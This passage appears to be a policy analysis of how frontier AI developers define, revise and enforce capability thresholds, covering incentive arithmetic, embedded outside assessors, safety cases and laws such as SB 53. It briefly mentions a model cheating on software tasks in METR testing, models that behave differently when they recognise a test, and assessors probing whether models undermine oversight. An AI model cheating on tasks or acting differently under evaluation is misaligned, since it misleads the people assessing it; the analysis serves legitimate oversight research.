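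Anthropic now makes some of its changes in companion documents. It published four versions of its legal compliance framework between December 2025 and July 2026 and withdrew the first three, so outsiders can't check its description of what changed. Changes to its Roadmap are easier to follow because *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the old goals. Anthropic reported there that on 6 October, almost three months early, it had met its goal of outperforming its bug bounty participants.

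A company can also leave its policy unchanged but dispute what it requires. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' policy changes and violations, concluded that when promises conflict with releasing a model, "the commitments seem to give way". Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the release of GPT-5.3-Codex as an example, arguing that the model's High rating in cybersecurity should have triggered safeguards against misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's framework requires those safeguards before large-scale internal use, so whether the company broke its rule depends on how its staff used the model.

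### Lines that stayed in place

Several models reached a line, or came close, while its wording stayed the same.

| Line | What happened | What the company then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons, May 2025 | Could not rule out Claude Opus 4 | Use safeguards it had already prepared |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Treated ChatGPT agent as High | Add safeguards before release |
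| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Add safeguards |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Declared Astra Critical | Meet a standard it had not yet written |
| Anthropic, AI research, November 2026 | Declared the threshold met | Carry out its own plans, with no automatic pause |

These cases suggest that developers don't always move a threshold when a model reaches it. They don't show that developers will keep to a threshold whatever the consequences, because none of these companies had to stop for longer than it chose. In three cases, the company had already reduced the required response or left it undecided. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4, and removed its promise to pause in February 2026, before it met the AI research threshold. OpenAI could write the Critical standard after it knew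 what Astra could do.

### Learning or convenience?

Developers may have moved the lines because they learned that the early ones were badly placed, or because keeping them had become costly.

If developers changed their thresholds because they were learning, each change should result from something the company found out. Changes should go in both directions, since a threshold can be set too high or too low, and most should concern capabilities and tests. If developers were acting for convenience, changes should come just before a threshold becomes expensive to keep, and most should weaken the requirements. They should especially affect what a company must do when a model crosses the threshold, because safeguards and delays are what cost money.

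The timing of the revisions does little to show which explanation is right. At the time of 10 of the 13 revisions, the company had models near or past a threshold. This fits both explanations, because a company learns most about a threshold when it has a model to test against it. Anthropic also had models near a threshold for nine months after May 2025 without revising its policy.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their frequency. The even split for capabilities fits the explanation that developers were learning, while the changes to responses fit convenience better. If convenience explained everything, we would also expect more weakening when models were close to a threshold. Weakening changes outnumbered strengthening ones by eight to four in the 10 revisions made when models were close, and by five to three in the other three revisions. These ratios differ little,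 though the numbers are too small to settle the question.

Individual changes often fit both explanations:

| Change | Evidence of learning | Evidence of convenience |
|---|---|---|
| Three companies stop using self-replication as a trigger, 2024–2025 | All reached a similar view within seven months | They no longer owed safeguards if a model gained the ability |
| Anthropic moves from testing every three months to every six, 2024 | Frequent deadlines had left less time for better tests | It had just missed a deadline by three days |
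| Anthropic excludes more insiders, May 2025 | It argued that theft by staff added little risk | It was about to release the first model under the standard |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind add clauses about rivals, 2025 | The clauses reflect no new finding about what a model can do | They make it easier to keep up with a less careful rival |
| Google DeepMind adds lower levels, April 2026 | It can act before a danger becomes severe | Little, since the change creates more work |
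| Anthropic adds a condition for AI research, July 2026 | The old wording could count progress that wasn't speeding up | It estimated that it was just below the line |

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found four ways it had fallen short. Among them, it had missed a testing deadline and had replaced its self-replication tasks without amending the policy, which may have required an amendment. It then relaxed or dropped the rules involved. A company might do this because the rules made its tests worse or because it simply disliked them, and it is difficult to tell which from the changes alone.

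The July condition on AI research probably made little difference. METR estimated in October that Anthropic was at roughly the pace the condition requires, and the older condition was at least as demanding. The timing still looks suspicious, because Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach and announced four months later that it had met it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is harder to explain as a response to new knowledge about models. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was a claim about competition, not a finding about what a model could do. The change might still have been right, but it removed the policy's most demanding response when Anthropic's models were close to several thresholds.

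Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments, and that without changelogs outsiders struggle to tell whether a change reflects learning or a weaker commitment. Even a perfect changelog wouldn't reveal a company's motive. The public evidence suggests that learning explains much of why companies moved their capability thresholds, but that convenience or fear of falling behind better explains why they now promise less when a model reaches a threshold.

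Anthropic's revisions to its policy since 2023 have mostly reduced what it is required to do. Even so, it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so the pause may go beyond what the policy demands. In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to do so in November.

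## What would make a threshold credible in advance

A threshold protects people only if the developer admits that a model has reached it and then takes the measures it promised. Outsiders can't know in advance whether a company's leaders will do this, but they can ask what the company would gain by staying silent and whether anyone else could tell that the model had reached the threshold.

### When declaring pays

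The figures in this example are invented. A developer has tested a new model, and the evidence leaves a 50% chance that the model has crossed a threshold. Declaring a crossing would cost the company $300 million in delays and extra safeguards, which it can save by saying nothing. But if it says nothing and the model has crossed, there is a 20% chance that outsiders will find out, perhaps through a leak or an accident, and the company will then lose $1 billion in fines, customers and reputation.

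The expected cost of silence is the chance of a crossing (0.5) times the chance of discovery (0.2) times the loss that follows ($1 billion), or $100 million. Declaring costs $300 million, so a company that counted only money would keep quiet. It would declare only if the expected cost of silence were more than $300 million.

| Chance that the model has crossed | Chance of discovery above which declaring pays |
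|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% or less | Declaring never pays |

Ambiguous evidence also lets the company say that the tests were unclear and that it acted in good faith, so discovery may cost it only $500 million. If there is a 50% chance that the model has crossed the threshold, silence would then be cheaper even if discovery were certain.

The company's calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. If a model that had crossed the threshold would do $10 billion of damage without safeguards, spending $300 million to remove a 50% chance of that damage would prevent an expected $5 billion in losses, but most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

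The calculation changes if an outside assessor sees the same evidence and publishes an opinion on whether it rules out a crossing. With evidence this unclear, there might be an 80% chance that the assessor says it can't rule one out. A company that had stayed silent would then have to spend the $300 million anyway, and might lose another $200 million because customers and officials trusted it less. Silence now has an expected cost of at least $400 million (0.8 × $500 million), so declaring is cheaper.

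A competent assessor can say within weeks whether the evidence rules out that the model had crossed the threshold, even if nobody ever finds out whether it had. This makes a difference only if the chance of a public contradiction is above 60%. If the company can withhold the important evidence or block publication, the chance might fall to 20%, and silence would again cost only $100 million.

Real companies care about more than money. Anthropic put costly safeguards on Claude Opus 4 without firmly concluding that the model required them. But outsiders have more reason to believe a promise if the company would keep it even under less scrupulous leaders. Most of the proposed remedies try to achieve this by reducing what a company loses when it declares a model dangerous, making the evidence clearer, or making a failure to declare more likely to be discovered or more damaging to the company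 if it is.

### Tests and pass marks fixed in advance

In 2023 the UK government described good practice as "pre-specifying risk thresholds" and committing to particular safeguards at each one. A developer could go further and publish the test, scoring rules and pass mark before it has a model to test, so that it could not decide after seeing the score that the score didn't matter. METR (2025) had asked OpenAI for clear criteria for its thresholds. When METR later described how OpenAI had followed up, OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft of one of the company's papers, which OpenAI considered confidential.

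The main objection is that a test can produce very different results depending on details that nobody settled beforehand. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete about half the time. According to eWEEK (2026), the estimate for Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. If a company had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been far below it or far above it, depending on how those attempts were counted.

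A developer can reduce this problem by choosing its tests a few weeks before each round of testing instead of years ahead. It could give an assessor the list of tests, the rules for handling cheating, and the results that would count as crossing the threshold. The tests would be reasonably up to date, and the developer still couldn't change the threshold after seeing the results. The plan would have to allow for surprises, but the assessor could report any change and the reason for it.

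### Safety buffers

A safety buffer gives a company time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous, but Anthropic found it hard to tell how close its models were to that point.

A buffer measured in effective compute also gives less warning as progress speeds up. At 35-fold growth a year, Anthropic's estimate for 2018 to 2024, a model would use up a sixfold buffer in about six months. If progress doubled in speed, the same buffer would last three months, and the company would need a 36-fold buffer (6²) for six months' warning. But a company with a buffer that large will stop many harmless models, and each unnecessary stop costs it money. It also has to predict what a model with 36 times the effective compute could do, which is harder than predicting the effect of a sixfold increase.

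Developers could instead measure the buffer in months. A company might promise to act once it expects a model to cross the threshold within six months. This rule adjusts to the speed of progress, though outsiders would find a forecast harder to check than a test score.

### Limits on risk, as in aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators limit the risk itself. For large passenger aircraft, American and European guidance says that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this number from experience. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so system faults caused about one serious accident per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided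 the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of one per billion hours.

Nuclear regulators use similar figures. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's risk of accidental death. It also aims for no more than one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average. People can argue about whether that is too many because the number is public and concerns the harm they care about. A threshold such as "significantly help" gives them no such number to debate.

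AI developers can't easily copy the method because they have no long record of accidents, and because attackers, unlike faulty valves, change their plans when a safeguard blocks them. Counting accidents would also take too long. To be 95% confident that a model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than one in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 years of experience without one. Engineers avoid that wait by testing each part and combining the failure rates, but nobody has failure rates for the steps in a biological attack.

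Software does not wear out at random, so aviation regulators don't put a failure probability on it. Instead, they ask for more rigorous design, testing and record-keeping when a mistake could be more serious. An AI model's behaviour is more like software than a turbine blade, so this part of aviation practice is probably the better one to copy. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) propose documentation for AI developers based partly on liability rules for aviation software and nuclear energy. They argue that without better records, outsiders will struggle to verify safety claims or decide who is liable after an accident.

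### Safeguards ready before they are needed

Admitting that a model needs safeguards costs a developer much less if it has already built and tested them. Suppose preparation cuts the cost of declaring in the example from $300 million to $80 million. Staying silent still has an expected cost of $100 million, so the company is better off declaring even without an assessor. Anthropic's handling of Opus 4 fits this pattern, since the company had prepared the ASL-3 safeguards before its tests failed to clear the model.

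A company may prepare for the wrong danger, or build safeguards that look good until someone attacks them, so it needs a way to show that its safeguards work. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear operators already write them. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) drew on the practice of those industries to rethink how AI developers should use safety cases.

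OpenAI published guidelines for such cases on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wrote that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models grow, which makes it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, described the main rules:

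- The document must cover alignment training, containment of the model, and monitoring.
- Someone else on the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the people running the training must answer it.
- A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
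- Auditors get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI's internal oversight committee can read it.
- After a serious incident, OpenAI publishes its findings once the investigation is over.

These rules apply to every large run of this kind, whatever the model can do. That may be their greatest strength, because a company that has to write a safety case anyway gains little by denying that a model has crossed a threshold. The veto also lets one worried executive stop a run without persuading the others.

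But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. OpenAI can also change the guidelines, and it expected to do so within weeks. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before leaving, doubted that more rules would be enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported his view that the problem was the company's culture, in which rushing from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. A dissenting report is of little use if its author has only two days to write it and the release date is already known.

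### Outside assessors with real access

An assessor can help only if it can see the evidence and publish an opinion on it. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before release, and the company controlled what they could say. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had the final say on what its system cards included from outside testers. METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams.

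Late testing misses some dangers. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, pointed out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

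In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies said they would let outside assessors work inside their offices. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and others signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which said that to be credible, such assessors should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

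OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo, METR, Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models) and Transluce (a nonprofit research lab).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
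| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a study of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

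Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see safety-case documents and many records of earlier training and tests. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

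Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can tell readers what access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

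The terms for talking to staff, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), are stricter. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI also can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

Critics thought this was much less than Altman had promised, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can talk substantively. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the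 four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In the incentive example, these terms would raise the chance of a public contradiction, since an assessor can at least report that OpenAI refused access. But the four assessors are examining alignment and safeguards, not whether a model has crossed one of OpenAI's capability thresholds. The ban on publishing results about internal models is also a limitation, because a threshold is most useful before a model is released.

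Anthropic's arrangement with METR provides more access, but it doesn't give METR a vote either. An outside party also checks each year whether Anthropic has followed the main procedures in its policy, GovAI notes, but a company can follow every procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion about a model.

The most serious objection to assessors is that they depend on the company they assess, which can end a pilot, choose a friendlier organisation, or become an important customer. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's work looked much like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned it down. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a developer's proposal for regulation, suggested that a government could do the assessments itself. Because there are only about five leading developers,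 this could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

### Making a line slow to move

A developer could promise to wait six months before any change that loosens a threshold takes effect. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4. With a six-month delay, it would have had to meet the old standard or postpone the model. Critics would also have had time to question the change. A delay would matter in most cases, since companies made 10 of their 13 revisions when they had models near or past a line.

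But a delay also keeps bad rules in place. Anthropic found that testing every three months left it too little time to improve its tests, and a delay would have forced it to continue for another two rounds. A company that knows it can't change its rules quickly may also write vaguer ones. Letting stricter rules take effect at once and delaying only looser ones would help, but many revisions tighten some rules and loosen others. Someone other than the company would need to decide whether a revision counted as stricter or looser.

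A simpler rule would judge each model by the policy in force when its training began. A developer could still change its policy, but the change would apply only to models it had not yet begun training. Developers now improve their models continually, so they would need to define when one model ends and the next begins. Even so, an outsider could check a date much more easily than a claim that a change was minor.

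### Thresholds shared between developers

Much of the cost of declaring a crossing comes from competition. If $250 million of the $300 million in the example is business the company would lose to rivals during a delay, a rule that delayed everyone would cut the cost to $50 million, making it financially worthwhile to declare.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one.

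OpenAI wants to use perplexity, along with other tests, to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a random choice among eight options. Any developer can calculate it, and OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its own models changed over time. But OpenAI has said that better reasoning can give models new abilities with less training. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same.

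An AI-assisted news analysis, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), noted that OpenAI's proposal specifies neither the first limit nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Downes's criticism is too harsh for an opening proposal, but companies could sign it today without changing anything they do.

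The harder problem is that each company would gain by breaking such an agreement while the others kept it. Somebody would have to inspect every developer, including those in other countries, and be able to penalise cheating. Rivals that agree to hold back their products may also face challenges under competition law. The companies that made promises at the Seoul summit avoided these problems by letting each signatory choose its own thresholds.

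### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice all deal with developers' thresholds, but none sets the level of ability at which a model counts as dangerous.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce on these models since 2 August 2026 |
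| Thresholds | Large developers must publish how they define and assess them | Much the same | Developers must define measurable levels of risk, including one they have not reached, and add a safety margin |
| At a threshold | Developers must follow their own framework | Much the same | They may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The state's attorney general, with a new oversight office | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
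| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Rewriting the line | Allowed, with the new text and reasons published within 30 days | Allowed on similar terms | Allowed, with a record of how and why, sent to the AI Office |

SB 53 legally requires a company to follow the framework it has written, but a company that rewrites its framework first may not be breaking the law. It has 30 days after a change to explain it, so it could loosen a threshold, release a model and only then give its reasons. The legal duty also gives companies a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU, and says it will update the document as its own processes and legal requirements change.

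SB 53 does make silence riskier in other ways. It protects employees who report serious dangers, which raises the chance of discovery, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a company with ambiguous evidence would have a defence.

The law also covers smaller disasters than the companies do. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concerns thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic says in its current policy that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and addresses California's definition in separate documents.

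A $1 million fine would make almost no difference to a company that could save $300 million by staying silent. The European fine could matter much more. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, 3% is $1.5 billion, which would raise the total loss from discovery in the example to $2.5 billion. With a 50% chance of a crossing, declaring would then have a lower expected cost than silence if the chance of discovery were above 24%, compared with 60% without the fine.

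The Code comes closest to letting someone other than the developer judge a model's risk. It generally expects developers to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and the Commission can question a developer's conclusion. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories still propose their own levels of risk and decide first whether a model's risk is acceptable.

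Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that OpenAI wants mandatory national safety rules in the United States, based on what models can do. The Institute for Security and Technology thought that liability for severe harm would be needed to give such rules real consequences, but that turning this principle into a workable legal standard would be the hardest part.

### If the science is too immature for fixed lines

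Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests should decide whether a model has passed a threshold. There is good evidence for this. Many tests have become too easy for models within months, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Three companies dropped self-replication as a trigger soon after adopting it. A developer that commits to the wrong threshold must either spend money on pointless safeguards or break its word, and people may then take its better promises less seriously.

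This argument is strong against pass marks set years ahead, buffers measured in effective compute, and numerical limits on the chance of an attack, because each depends on knowledge that developers don't have. It is much weaker against the other remedies, since a company can prepare safeguards, write down its test plan before a round of testing, or wait before loosening a rule without knowing exactly where danger begins.

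The argument also counts against leaving the decision to the developer. If the science is too poor to establish what result would mean a model had crossed the threshold, the company cannot be confident that no model has. An outside assessor would be just as uncertain, but could admit it without losing $300 million.

When the tests can't settle the matter, the policy has to specify a default. If the company has already built a filter, the sensible default is to switch it on. This is also the easiest kind of promise to believe, as the figures in the example show. If declaring that the model has crossed the threshold costs $80 million, and being contradicted by an assessor would cost a further $200 million in lost trust, the company is better off declaring as long as the chance of contradiction is above 29%. An assessor with fairly limited access could make contradiction that likely.

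Promises to halt development are much harder to make credible. If declaring a crossing meant a halt that cost the company $5 billion, the same assessor would have to be 96% likely to publicly contradict the company for not declaring it. No assessor working with ambiguous evidence could be that predictable. Only a far larger penalty, or a rule that also stopped its rivals, would give the company a financial reason to declare.
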